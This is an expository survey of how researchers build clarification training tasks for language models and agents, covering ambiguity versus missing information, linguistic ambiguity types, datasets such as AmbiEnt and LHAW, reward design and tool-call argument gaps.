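# Ambiguity taxonomies used to generate clarification training tasks

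## What does a clarification training task look like?

Clarification training teaches a language model to ask its user a question when a request leaves unclear what the user wants. It matters most for agents, which are models that use tools such as email, files or a web browser, because an agent may act on a wrong guess before anyone notices. Researchers often create the training tasks themselves by taking a complete task and removing part of it or making part of it vague. They choose what to change using a taxonomy, which lists the ways a request can be unclear. During training, a second model that has the complete task answers the first model's questions.

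*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to send the report to the team, which leaves open which team is meant and whether to use email or chat. If an office worker who belongs to both a sales team and a planning team makes this request, "the team" has two readings and the agent has to pick one. The channel is missing information rather than an ambiguous phrase, and the agent has to know it or guess it to do what the worker intends.

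### Ambiguity, missing information and vagueness

A request is underspecified when it does not settle what the user wants, for whatever reason. It is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. It has missing information when it has only one reading but omits something the agent needs to carry it out as intended.

Vagueness is different from ambiguity. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, contrast the word "harmful", which can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, with the word "tall", which has a single meaning but no exact height at which it begins to apply. An instruction to list the top customers is ambiguous if "top" could refer to revenue or number of orders. It is also vague about the cutoff for "top", and it omits the period to cover.

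The same task can be ambiguous or missing information, depending on its wording. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 48 agent tasks, starts from a request for an exact count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary of the file, which could mean several things. The version with missing information names the file but not the deliverable.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines missing information mathematically. It treats a task as a set of variables linked by constraints, where one variable is the answer. Information is missing when the known values leave more than one answer possible, and the degree of the gap, *k*, is the smallest number of further variables whose values would always settle the answer. In the paper's example, the answer is an animal that can swim, and the candidates are a shark,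 a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Knowing whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers separates all four, and no two traits are enough, so *k* is 3.

Ambiguity and missing information are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the sentence "Jane's sister will come to visit", which people sometimes call ambiguous when Jane has several sisters. "The team" is similar because it has one relevant meaning but two candidates fit it. Pu and colleagues classify it as missing context and reserve "underspecification" for missing information alone. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) instead treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as something that arises between a query and its context. Two papers that report results on "underspecified" requests may therefore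 have tested different things.

The distinction matters for training because a careful reader can find rival readings in the wording, while a missing detail may leave no trace in the text. The model then has to know what the task requires before it can notice the gap. Missing details are not always harder, though. Pu and colleagues found that a loose phrase such as "the file" often led agents into confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail outright could make the gap easier to see.

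### The parts of a training task

A training task has four parts: the intended task, the weakened request, a simulated user and a way of scoring the result. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete example from image generation, in which the intended tasks are very detailed descriptions of photographs.

A language model first splits each description into small details and attaches a yes-or-no check to each, such as whether the car is red. The researchers then hide between 1 and 15 of these details, and another model rewrites the rest as a natural request. The trained model sees only this request. Its questions go to the simulated user, a language model that has the full description, answers only what the trained model asks, and never volunteers anything. When the questions stop, the trained model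 writes its own description of the image, and a judge, again a language model, runs the checks for the hidden details. The score is

$$u = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i \, \chi_i(y)}{\sum_{i \in H} w_i}$$

where *H* is the set of hidden details, *y* is the final description, χ is 1 if the description passes the check for detail *i* and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the importance of that detail. During training the researchers set every weight to 1, so the score is simply the share of hidden details that the model recovered.

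Tasks in other domains have the same parts. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) gives a medical example in which the intended task describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure, acute chest pain and a set of ECG findings, and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The weakened request mentions only a patient with chest pain and an ECG. A checklist records the missing details: the patient's age, the medical history, the sudden onset and the ECG findings. Here a single model both simulates the user and scores the trained model against the checklist.

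The simulated user must not volunteer details, because then any question, however idle, would draw out the hidden information and earn a high score. Pu and colleagues' simulated user answers only questions about the parts they removed, and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. M R and colleagues also built an impatient version that can stop answering at any point, on the theory that a model trained with it would learn to ask its best questions first. The evidence so far does not support this theory. When tested with impatient users and a fixed question budget, the model trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of hidden details, while the model trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

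A model can answer correctly by luck, which complicates scoring. On an older medical benchmark, MediQ, Huang and colleagues report that a model with 30 billion parameters answered roughly 60–70% of cases correctly from the incomplete opening information. They therefore record separately whether the model had gathered enough information to determine the answer. M R and colleagues also test each model with no questions allowed. Their untrained model recovered 14.8% of hidden details that way and the trained one 13.6%, so training had barely changed the guessing. When each model could ask one question per hidden detail, the figures were 27.7% and 78.2%, which shows that training had improved the questions.

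### One episode, with and without a question

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) illustrates the choice between answering and asking with a user who wants to know who won the US Open and has the women's singles in mind. One model immediately answers Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and gets no credit. Another first asks which event the user means, learns that it is the women's singles, answers Coco Gauff, and gets full credit. The second model had to decide to ask, find a question that distinguished the two readings, and use the reply, and an episode can go wrong at any of these steps.

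Models without clarification training mostly guess. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines deep research agents, which search for sources and write long answers. It sorts their responses to underspecified queries into three kinds: answering without noticing the missing information, answering under a stated assumption, and asking for clarification. Every agent most often answered without noticing the missing information.

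Asking is not always the better choice, though. Zhang and Choi point out that one reading often dominates. For example, someone who says a friend is from Boston rarely means Boston, Georgia. A question can also reveal something about the user without helping the agent decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers wouldn't help the agent choose, but asking about an arrival deadline may.

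### How the score changes the model

Researchers use two main methods to train models on such episodes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues that contain good questions, as training makes the words of those dialogues more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes behaviour that scored well more probable and the rest less probable.

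Many of the projects here use a form of reinforcement learning with the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method judges each attempt against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{U_i - \bar{U}}{s + \delta}$$

Here *U* is the score of attempt *i*, *Ū* is the group's average score, *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A positive *A* makes the attempt's words more likely in future.

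Suppose the hidden details of the office request are the team and the channel, each worth half a point, and the model makes four attempts. The first guesses both wrongly and scores 0. The second asks which team, guesses the wrong channel, and scores 0.5. The third asks about the file format, which isn't a hidden detail, guesses the team and channel wrongly, and scores 0. The fourth asks about both hidden details and scores 1. The average is 0.375, so before any division the fourth attempt is 0.625 above average, the second is 0.125 above, and the first and third are 0.375 below. Training therefore pushes the model towards asking about teams and channels and away from asking about file formats.

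M R and colleagues ran 32 attempts per task and subtracted the average score from each, without dividing by the standard deviation. A detail that the model can guess in every attempt raises all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But if the model doesn't ask about a certain kind of gap in any of the attempts, training has no example of that question to reinforce. Huang and colleagues address this in CLEAT by running paired continuations from the same point in a conversation, some that begin with a chosen question and some that let the model proceed as it normally would. The difference in average score estimates the question's effect, and part of the budget goes to questions that the current model would seldom choose.

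Some projects also score the questions themselves. Zhao and colleagues deduct 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that covers none of the checklist. A question that covers part of the checklist earns 0.8, and one that covers all of it earns 1. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also uses separate reward signals for when to ask and how to ask.

The two methods often work in sequence. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model to ask questions about incomplete software bug reports before a separate agent attempted the repair. They used 3,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, then 1,000 tasks for reinforcement learning with GRPO. The agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs with no questions, 24.2% with questions from the fine-tuned model, 36.8% with questions from the model after reinforcement learning, and 41.6% when given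 the full report. After fine-tuning alone, the model often asked for details already in the report or asked stock questions. The result favours reinforcement learning but does not quite isolate its effect, since the later stage also used new tasks and a reward designed for this kind of work.

### Four uses of a category label

The most direct way to use a taxonomy's categories, such as a missing constraint or a word with two meanings, is as instructions to the generator, the model that writes the weakened requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues label which of six kinds of information a bug report contains, pick some of those kinds at random, and have a model rewrite the report without them. *ClarifySTL* (2026) similarly uses a teacher model to find elements of engineering requirements, such as numerical thresholds, and make them vague according to a taxonomy.

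Builders can also use labels to set quotas for the data mix. The most common quota is for requests that need no clarifying question. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) mixes incomplete and complete mathematics problems in equal numbers, on the grounds that a model trained only on incomplete ones would see gaps in complete ones too. The training set in *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) contains 967 ambiguous queries, 1,800 clear ones, and 742 that look ambiguous but are clear from the surrounding conversation or documents. Builders can also set quotas for the categories of underspecification, giving each an equal share or favouring some.

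A label can act as a weight in the reward. Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated how much each kind of information contributes to a successful repair and rewarded the model's questions accordingly. The reward was 0.340 for a question about the error itself and 0.065 for one about external references. The trained model asked about the error in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. When the researchers removed this part of the reward, the share of bugs fixed fell from 36.8% to 32.0%.

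Finally, labels let researchers break down test results by type of ambiguity, but only within one taxonomy, because labels do not carry over from one taxonomy to another. For example, in *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025) found a question about the "real name" of a film character that one paper classes as lacking a detail and another as having a literal and an implied reading.

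An average clarification rate can hide a category that the model never asks about. In Huang and colleagues' AM-Bench, the model GPT-5.6 Luna, paired with NanoBot, a software framework that connects a model to its tools, asked for clarification in 4.6% of underspecified runs. It asked in 14.6% of runs with a missing goal, but in none of the 288 runs in which the constraints, the rules on what the agent may do, were ambiguous or missing. The average also depends on the mix of categories in the test, so a test with only missing goals would have put the same system at 14.6%.

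A completion score can hide even more. Across all the systems in AM-Bench, agents completed 77.5% of tasks when the constraints were missing and 77.0% when the request was complete, but every completed run with missing constraints broke a rule the user had in mind. Failures in rare categories are the easiest to miss. Among the 112 badly underspecified bug reports from which Vijayvargiya and colleagues drew their taxonomy, only 3% lacked version or environment details. On a test with those proportions, a model that never asked about versions would lose about three points at most.

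## What kinds of ambiguity lie in the wording?

Many ambiguity categories come from linguistics. Linguists sort ambiguous sentences by the source of the extra meaning, which may be a word, the grammar, the order in which words like "every" and "not" apply, or an expression that could refer to more than one thing. An assistant needs a different clarifying question for each source.

### Lexical and syntactic ambiguity

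Lexical ambiguity occurs when a word has more than one meaning that fits the request. Suppose a manager at a company with offices in London and New York tells an assistant to "table the budget proposal." In British English, "table" means to put forward for discussion, while in American English it means to postpone discussion. The assistant can find out which the manager means by asking whether the proposal should go on the next agenda or come off it.

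An ambiguous word may have unrelated meanings, as "bat" does when it refers to the animal or to baseball equipment. When the meanings are related, linguists call this polysemy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "in", since being in a car, in trouble and in someone's thoughts all draw on the idea of containment. Related meanings are easy to overlook. In an office, "close the Henderson account" could mean ending business with a client or deactivating a login, and the assistant would have to ask which.

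Syntactic ambiguity occurs when the same words can combine into more than one grammatical structure. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, give the example of a customer who tells a shopping agent to return "the phone and computer accessories I purchased last month". Brackets show the two structures:

- return [the phone] and [the computer accessories]
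- return the [phone and computer] accessories

Each word means the same thing in both readings, but the customer sends back the phone in one and keeps it in the other. The agent can ask whether the customer wants to return the phone itself.

### Scope ambiguity

Words such as "every", "a", "not" and "must" apply to a stretch of the sentence, which linguists call their scope. When a sentence contains several of them, the order in which they apply can change its meaning. Take the instruction "every reviewer must check a file", and leave "must" aside for now. Let *R*(*x*) mean that *x* is a reviewer, *F*(*y*) that *y* is a file, and *C*(*x*, *y*) that *x* checks *y*. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one".

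On the any-file reading, each reviewer checks at least one file, and the files may differ:

$$\forall x\,\bigl(R(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(F(y) \wedge C(x,y))\bigr)$$

On the same-file reading, there is at least one file that all the reviewers check:

$$\exists y\,\bigl(F(y) \wedge \forall x\,(R(x) \rightarrow C(x,y))\bigr)$$

Suppose Ana checks only the contract, Ben only the budget, and Chloe only the schedule. Then the any-file reading is true and the same-file reading is false. The reverse can't happen, because if all three check the same file, each of them has checked a file. An assistant that assigns the budget to everyone therefore satisfies both readings, but a manager who wanted all three documents covered would find two of them unread. To find out which reading is meant, the assistant can ask, "Should all the reviewers check the same file?"

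"Must" also has a scope, which splits the same-file reading in two. The manager may have a particular file in mind, or may only require that the reviewers agree on one, in which case the question "Which file?" has no answer yet.

Negation creates a similar ambiguity. "All that glitters is not gold" could mean that nothing that glitters is gold or that some things that glitter are not. An assistant that reads "all staff should not get this email" may have to ask whether anyone should get it.

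### Referential ambiguity

Referential ambiguity occurs when an expression could refer to more than one thing. If a user writes "forward Dana's message to Priya and remind her about the deadline", "her" could be Dana or Priya, and the assistant can ask which of them to remind. The ambiguity can be harder to spot when a pronoun follows "every". In "Tell every driver to clean his van", "his van" could mean each driver's own van or the van of one man the user has already mentioned.

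Readers often decide what a pronoun refers to by working out how two statements are connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him". "Him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and Stanley if she was joining in. "Ben rejected Omar's draft. Send him the style guide." is ambiguous in the same way. The guide goes to Omar if it is meant to help with the next draft, and to Ben if it is meant to show that the rejected draft was fine.

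Taxonomies draw the boundary of referential ambiguity in different places. *From Modal to Multimodal Ambiguities* (2017) places it on the border between semantics (the meanings of words and sentences) and pragmatics (what speakers do with them). *Clarifying Ambiguities* (2025) lists the four types in Abg-CoQA, a collection of ambiguous questions from conversations, which puts unclear pronouns and questions that match several events in separate types. Where the boundary falls affects which training tasks builders produce. A generator instructed to create unclear pronouns won't produce phrases like "the team" or "the file", which may well appear in requests to an office assistant.

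### Pragmatic ambiguity

Sometimes the words and grammar are clear but the speech act, what a person does by saying something, such as asking, requesting or warning, is not. "Can you delete these?" may be a question about whether the assistant can delete the files or a request to delete them. Wu and colleagues include a similar example in Chinese, in which a nurse asks a patient, "Can you close the window?" The exact wording affects which reading is more likely. "Can you pass the salt?" is easier to hear as a request than "Are you able to pass the salt?"

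If the assistant only answers "yes" when the user wanted the files deleted, the user has to send one more message, but if it deletes them when the user was only asking, the loss may be permanent. The reply "Yes, shall I delete them now?" works for either reading.

Some taxonomies use "pragmatic" more broadly, for any gap between what a sentence literally means and what the speaker conveys. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", which may express a worry or break bad news. This category covers speech acts, implied limits and politeness, so two training tasks labeled "pragmatic" may have little in common.

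### How linguists test for ambiguity

A word can cover different cases with a single meaning. Zwicky and Sadock, in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, contrast two sentences. "They saw her duck" is ambiguous because "duck" can mean a bird or a movement. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" leaves open whether the sister is older or younger than the speaker, but "sister" has one general meaning that covers both.

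Linguists have several tests for telling ambiguous words from general ones. In the contradiction test, they apply a word to something and deny that it applies in the same sentence. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true if the speaker is standing by a river. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" can't be true, even though an aunt can be a mother's sister or a father's sister. The test therefore counts "bank" as ambiguous and "aunt" as general.

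The identity test uses sentences that apply one expression to two subjects. "Morton tossed down his lunch" could mean that Morton ate it quickly or threw it on the ground. Two people give four possible combinations, but "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" has only two natural readings, in which both men did the same thing. A general expression would allow all four. For example, "Morton and Oliver each phoned a sister" is fine if one sister is older and the other younger.

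The identity test fails when one meaning includes the other. "Dog" can mean any canine or only a male one. If I saw a male and Harold saw a female, "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" is true on the broader meaning, so we can't use it to tell whether the mixed reading exists. Scope creates the same problem, because the same-file reading implies the any-file reading. For this reason the philosophers Pietroski and Hornstein have questioned whether sentences like "every man loves a woman" are ambiguous at all.

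The test also gives false positives. "Grobman is a real genius, and so is Chomsky" is hard to hear as sarcastic about Grobman and sincere about Chomsky, so by the test "genius" would be ambiguous between a very clever person and a very stupid one. Metaphors are a bigger problem, since a sentence about jumping into a pit of alligators has no fixed number of metaphorical uses. Zwicky and Sadock attribute these cases to the listener's expectations, since someone who notices that a speaker is being insincere tends to assume the insincerity will continue.

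Polysemy also complicates ambiguity tests. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds slightly odd because it describes both a text and a stack of paper. The oddness disappears in "still thought provoking although yellowed with age", which combines the same two meanings. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* argues that, on several theories of these sentences, such cases don't refute the tests, but concedes that they may be much harder to carry out than philosophers had thought.

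The tests help task builders assign labels, but they do not determine whether a model should ask for clarification. "Filet mignon" is general because it covers both cooked and raw meat. A waiter who serves it raw has made a mistake, but a butcher can sell it raw. A general word can therefore ruin a task as badly as an ambiguous one, and the problem in that case is that the request is missing information.

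### The taxonomy of Li and colleagues

*A Taxonomy of Ambiguity Types for NLP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides ambiguity in English into eleven types. Four are lexical, syntactic, scopal and coreferential ambiguity, and the coreferential type covers only pronouns. The table illustrates the other seven with requests an assistant might receive.

| Type | Request | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
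| Elliptical (omitted words) | Send Dana her contract, and do the same for Priya. | Priya gets Dana's contract, or Priya's own. |
| Collective or distributive | Have Sam and Jess write a report. | They write one together, or one each. |
| Implicative (implied meaning) | Get quotes from two suppliers. | Exactly two, or at least two. |
| Presuppositional (what the speaker takes for granted) | Email Priya too. | As well as emailing other people, or as well as phoning Priya. |
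| Idiomatic | Pull the plug on the old server. | End the service, or disconnect the power cable. |
| Generic or non-generic | Book a car when the client visits. | For every visit, or for the coming one. |
| Type or token (a kind or an individual thing) | Give Ben the same laptop as Priya. | The same model, or the machine that Priya uses. |

Li and colleagues wanted types that would be easy to capture in a dataset and would challenge models in different ways, and they did not try to satisfy every linguistic theory. The paper describes work in progress. They still planned to count the examples of each type, add more of the rare ones and test models on each type, so the idea that the eleven types pose different problems for a model was a hypothesis.

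Other researchers have merged the types into shorter lists. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) groups them into lexical, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic ambiguity. Tanjim and colleagues use only syntactic, semantic and contextual categories. They classify scope ambiguity as contextual, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia treats it as syntactic. *Clarifying Ambiguities* notes that no taxonomy is widely accepted.

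The choice of list matters when each category gets an equal share of the training tasks. With 1,100 tasks, lexical ambiguity would get 100 under the eleven-type list and 275 under the four-type list, so each dataset would be balanced only with respect to its own taxonomy.

### How AmbiEnt pairs sentences with rewrites

AmbiEnt is an English dataset by Liu and colleagues that pairs ambiguous sentences with clear rewrites. It uses natural language inference, in which a reader decides whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. An ambiguity counts only if it changes the answer. For example, the premise is "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis is that they are not a couple. If the premise means they are married to each other, the hypothesis is false. If it means both are married, perhaps to other people, the hypothesis could be true or false.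 AmbiEnt stores both answers, each with a rewrite of the premise that allows only that answer.

The researchers wrote or selected 142 examples and generated the rest with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. They searched an existing dataset for examples on which two annotators had disagreed, since disagreement can be a sign of ambiguity, and grouped each one with its four most similar neighbours. InstructGPT then wrote 104,071 new sentence pairs in the same pattern, which automatic filters reduced to 16,826. Linguistics students annotated 2,616 of these, two to each pair, and the researchers reviewed the results. Both groups discarded poor examples, leaving 1,503, which brought the total to 1,645 with the original 142. Only about 580 of the examples (35.2%) are ambiguous.

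The rewrites are on average only 2.36 words longer than the originals, but crowdworkers agreed much more on how to label them. When nine workers labelled each ambiguous example, their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.67 on the rewritten versions. The workers also accepted 96.7% of the rewrites as possible readings of the original, compared with 46.7% of decoy sentences. These results are good evidence that the readings are real and that the original disagreement came largely from the wording.

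Each ambiguous sentence in AmbiEnt, together with its rewrites, resembles part of a training task. The sentence corresponds to the weakened request, and each rewrite to a possible intended task. But AmbiEnt has no simulated user and nothing for an assistant to do. Liu and colleagues also considered the dataset too small to set aside a training portion. They left out vague words such as "tall", so a generator that copies AmbiEnt's examples would not learn to produce them.

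### Uneven supply

Liu and colleagues labelled a random sample of 100 ambiguous examples from AmbiEnt to see which types of ambiguity it contains. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) later paired each ambiguous sentence in the dataset with each of its clear rewrites, so a sentence with two rewrites counts twice.

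| Category | Share of Liu and colleagues' sample | Pairs used by Nikas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 44.8% | 621 |
| Lexical | 20.0% | 305 |
| Syntactic | 8.6% | 95 |
| Scope | 7.6% | 112 |
| Coreference | 2.9% | too few |
| Figurative | 1.9% | too few |
| Other | 14.3% | too few |

The coreference share is about three cases. Nikas and colleagues looked for traces of each category inside language models and had to leave coreference out. They credit the category labels to Li and colleagues, but "pragmatic" comes from the earlier list by Liu and colleagues and isn't one of the eleven types. Both taxonomies are therefore still in use, though somewhat mixed.

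These numbers reflect how the researchers collected the data. Liu and colleagues warn that the mix in AmbiEnt may not match ordinary language. The labelling rules also affected the counts. When a case fitted two categories, the annotators chose the one earlier in their list, which favoured lexical over pragmatic. A builder who draws examples from AmbiEnt without adjusting the mix would get about fifteen pragmatic cases for every unclear pronoun, a ratio that doesn't reflect what users ask for.

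### Categories that depend on the language

Wu and colleagues built a Chinese dataset with three main categories and nine subcategories. They report 900 sentences, although the category counts add up to 902: 218 lexical, 327 syntactic and 357 semantic-pragmatic. The last group includes 101 speech-act cases and 123 that depend on cultural knowledge, such as a matchmaker calling someone 老实, which can be praise for being well behaved or a hint that the person is dull.

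Some of the examples are ambiguous only because of how Chinese works. In 这个门没有锁, the last character can be the noun "lock" or the verb "to lock", and 没有 can mean "does not have" or "has not". So the sentence can mean that the door has no lock or that nobody has locked it, and an English speaker has to choose between the two. Similarly, 组织人员 can mean "organize the personnel" or "the staff responsible for organizing". The nurse's question about the window, by contrast, is ambiguous in the same way in both languages.

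Syntactic cases make up 36% of the Chinese dataset and 8.6% of the AmbiEnt sample. The two teams gathered sentences and defined categories differently, so the gap doesn't show that Chinese has more syntactic ambiguity. Still, a mix of ambiguity types that suits one language may not suit another. Liu and colleagues point out that AmbiEnt has few cases of ambiguity in a word's internal structure, which are very common in Turkish and Finnish.

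A general word that is clear in one language can also be too vague to translate into another. English has one word for "uncle", but Croatian uses *stric* for a father's brother and *ujak* for a mother's brother. To translate "invite my uncle" into Croatian, an assistant needs to know whose brother he is, which the English speaker had no reason to mention.

### Which ambiguities change the outcome?

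An ambiguity matters to an assistant if its readings call for different actions and the context doesn't settle which reading is meant. The linguistic type of the ambiguity is not enough to determine whether it matters. For example, "Have Sam and Jess write a report" and "thank Sam and Jess for solving the puzzle" both have a collective and a distributive reading. The assistant has to set up either one report assignment or two, but it can send the same thank-you message under both readings.

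Grammar and general knowledge resolve many ambiguities before anyone notices them. In "I want to see you duck", the grammar rules out the bird. "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" could mean that the same person keeps crashing, but nobody understands it that way. Lexical ambiguity is probably often resolved like this, because the rest of the request tends to fit only one meaning. Unclear pronouns seem more likely to remain ambiguous, since Dana and Priya may be equally plausible people to remind.

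People also rely on shared knowledge that a model may not have. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025) gives the example "When did we become a unified country?" Two people from the same country would understand who "we" refers to. Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct assumed it meant the United States, which makes the answer useless to a user from anywhere else.

AmbiEnt and the Chinese dataset cannot show how often each type of ambiguity would require a clarifying question in practice. Neither attaches actions to the readings, and both select for sentences that remain ambiguous. Wu and colleagues, for instance, kept only sentences that their annotators could not easily resolve. Task builders therefore have to design the context as well as the sentence. A request to return "the phone and computer accessories" needs a question only if the customer bought a phone, phone accessories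 and computer accessories last month. If the order history contains no phone, the agent can resolve the ambiguity by checking it, and a training task that rewards asking would teach the agent to bother the customer instead.

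## What can be missing when the wording is clear?

"Prepare the April payroll" has only one sensible reading, but it leaves out whether to include people who left mid-month, what the overtime rate is, and where to save the file. Taxonomies of missing information sort such gaps by the function each missing detail would have served.

### Goals, constraints, inputs and context

Pu and colleagues' taxonomy for LHAW has four dimensions with 17 subdivisions in total. The goal is what to produce, constraints are the rules for producing it, inputs are the sources to use, and context is the background an agent needs to understand the request. The table applies the taxonomy to the payroll request, with details that the complete request might contain and questions the assistant could ask if those details were missing.

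| Dimension | Subdivision | Detail in the complete request | Question if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Target | A payroll report | What should I produce? |
| Goal | Format | An Excel file | Do you want a spreadsheet or a PDF? |
| Goal | Content | Columns for name and total earnings | Which columns do you need? |
| Goal | Acceptance | The total matches the finance department's figure | What should the total agree with? |
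| Constraint | Numeric bound | At most 20 hours of overtime per person | Is there a cap on overtime? |
| Constraint | Precision | Amounts to two decimal places | Should I round to whole dollars? |
| Constraint | Temporal | 1 to 30 April | Which dates does the pay period cover? |
| Constraint | Selection | Current employees only | Should I include people who have left? |
| Constraint | Method | Sort by department | What order should the names be in? |
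| Input | Source | The attendance file, not the door-badge log | Which record of hours should I use? |
| Input | Location | The HR attendance folder | Where is the file? |
| Input | Identifier | april-attendance-data.csv | Which file in the folder? |
| Input | Version | The corrected copy from 2 May | Should I use the original or the correction? |
| Context | Terminology | "Core staff" means permanent employees | Who counts as core staff? |
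| Context | Business logic | Overtime pays 1.5 times the normal rate after 40 hours | How does overtime pay work here? |
| Context | Conventions | Amounts are in US dollars | Which currency should I use? |
| Context | Tool knowledge | Managers approve reports inside the payroll system | How do I get the report approved? |

A detail's dimension depends on its role, not its form. The 40 hours in the overtime rule is a number, but it counts as context because it is part of how the company calculates pay. The 20-hour cap is a constraint on this particular report, but it would fit either dimension if it were company policy.

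An agent can fill some gaps by searching its environment. In their instructions for rating details, Pu and colleagues say that an agent could find an input file by listing a folder's contents, but could not discover the exact name the user wants for an output file. When an input is missing, the agent therefore often has reason to search before asking.

Searching can also reveal that a detail is missing. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured details in coding and database tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. One task is to count "quick pit stops" in a database. An agent may assume that the database defines "quick" until it looks and finds no cutoff. Claude Opus 4.6's questions resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the databases, but 11% when it had only the written request and the questioning tool.

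Removing a detail does not always make a request incomplete. In one example, Pu and colleagues start with a request to use an attendance file and a list of salary rates "to calculate the total earnings for each employee". They delete the quoted words and expect the agent to ask what it should calculate. But the shortened request still specifies a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings", which more or less answers the question.

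The context dimension also includes some ambiguity, although LHAW is meant to cover only missing information. LHAW's signs of missing context include "referent ambiguity", and the phrase "the team" doesn't fit well into any of the four context subdivisions.

### Missing arguments in tool calls

Missing information is easiest to detect when an agent is about to call a tool. Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable list of the values it accepts (called arguments or parameters) that marks which ones are required. An alarm tool might require a time and accept an optional label. If the user says "Set an alarm to wake me up", even a simple program can detect that the time is missing. No schema exists for "prepare the April payroll", so the assistant has to work out what a payroll report requires.

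Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, studied how often people leave such fields empty. They gave ten volunteers descriptions of 100 real tools, collected 1,000 instructions for using them, and sorted the faulty ones into four types. They then used these types to build NoisyToolBench, a set of 200 flawed requests.

| Type of fault | Share of faulty instructions | Recommended response |
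|---|---|---|
| Missing key information | 56.0% | Ask for it |
| Incorrect information | 17.3% | Ask for the correct information |
| Beyond what the tools can do | 15.3% | Tell the user and make no call |
| Several possible references | 11.3% | Point out the candidates and ask |

The volunteers knew which tools they were writing for. People who have never seen a tool's description may well leave out more, or ask for things that no tool can do, so the shares are only a rough guide to ordinary use.

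An agent needs to ask about an empty field only when neither the conversation nor its other tools can supply the value. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about today's weather without naming a place. A phone assistant could get the place from the phone's location.

Language models can also fill a required field with an invented value, which makes the tool call look complete. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user wants to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company. The baseline model picks Apple and adds it. When the user then names Zeta Corp, the model adds it too but leaves Apple on the list. A model trained with the paper's method asks for the company's name before it calls any tool. A program would have to check where each value came from, as well as whether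 the field was filled, to catch the baseline's mistake automatically.

A value the user supplies may still be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about the director of "The Matrix", a title they say could match several films. The title field is filled, so checking the input against the schema does not reveal the ambiguity, and they consider this type harder to detect than a missing value.

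A missing argument can belong to any of LHAW's four dimensions. An alarm time is a constraint, a file path is an input, and an email's recipient is context. A model trained only on missing arguments could therefore see examples from all four dimensions without ever seeing a gap that the tool's schema doesn't reveal. For example, an email tool's schema requires body text but accepts any text, so it doesn't reveal when the user has left out something the message needs to say.

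### Unstated preferences

A preference is something the user would like but does not require. Suppose a traveller asks for a flight from New York to San Francisco on Friday. The request gives the origin, destination and date, which is all a flight search needs, and any flight that day would satisfy it. The traveller would rather not change planes, but neither the request nor the schema shows that this detail is missing. The agent has to know that travellers often care about layovers.

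An option that breaks a constraint is useless, while one that goes against a preference is only less appealing. If the traveller has to be at a meeting by five o'clock, they can't use a flight that lands at six, but they might accept a layover instead of a direct flight if it saved $200. For a constraint, the agent needs to ask what the limit is. For a preference, it may also need to ask how much the user would give up for it.

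Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserBench*, built travel-planning tasks around unstated preferences. They collected 82 of them, covering flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants, and combined them at random to make each task. The simulated user begins with the basic details of the trip and a list of what to book. After that, its reply depends on how the agent asks:

- If the agent asks a specific question about something the user cares about, the user reveals one preference indirectly. A user who wants a direct flight might mention a tight schedule and a liking for routes with little time in transit.
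- If the agent asks a specific question about anything else, the user has no preference to report.
- If the agent asks a general question, such as "Do you have any preferences for the car?", the user calls it too vague and reveals nothing.
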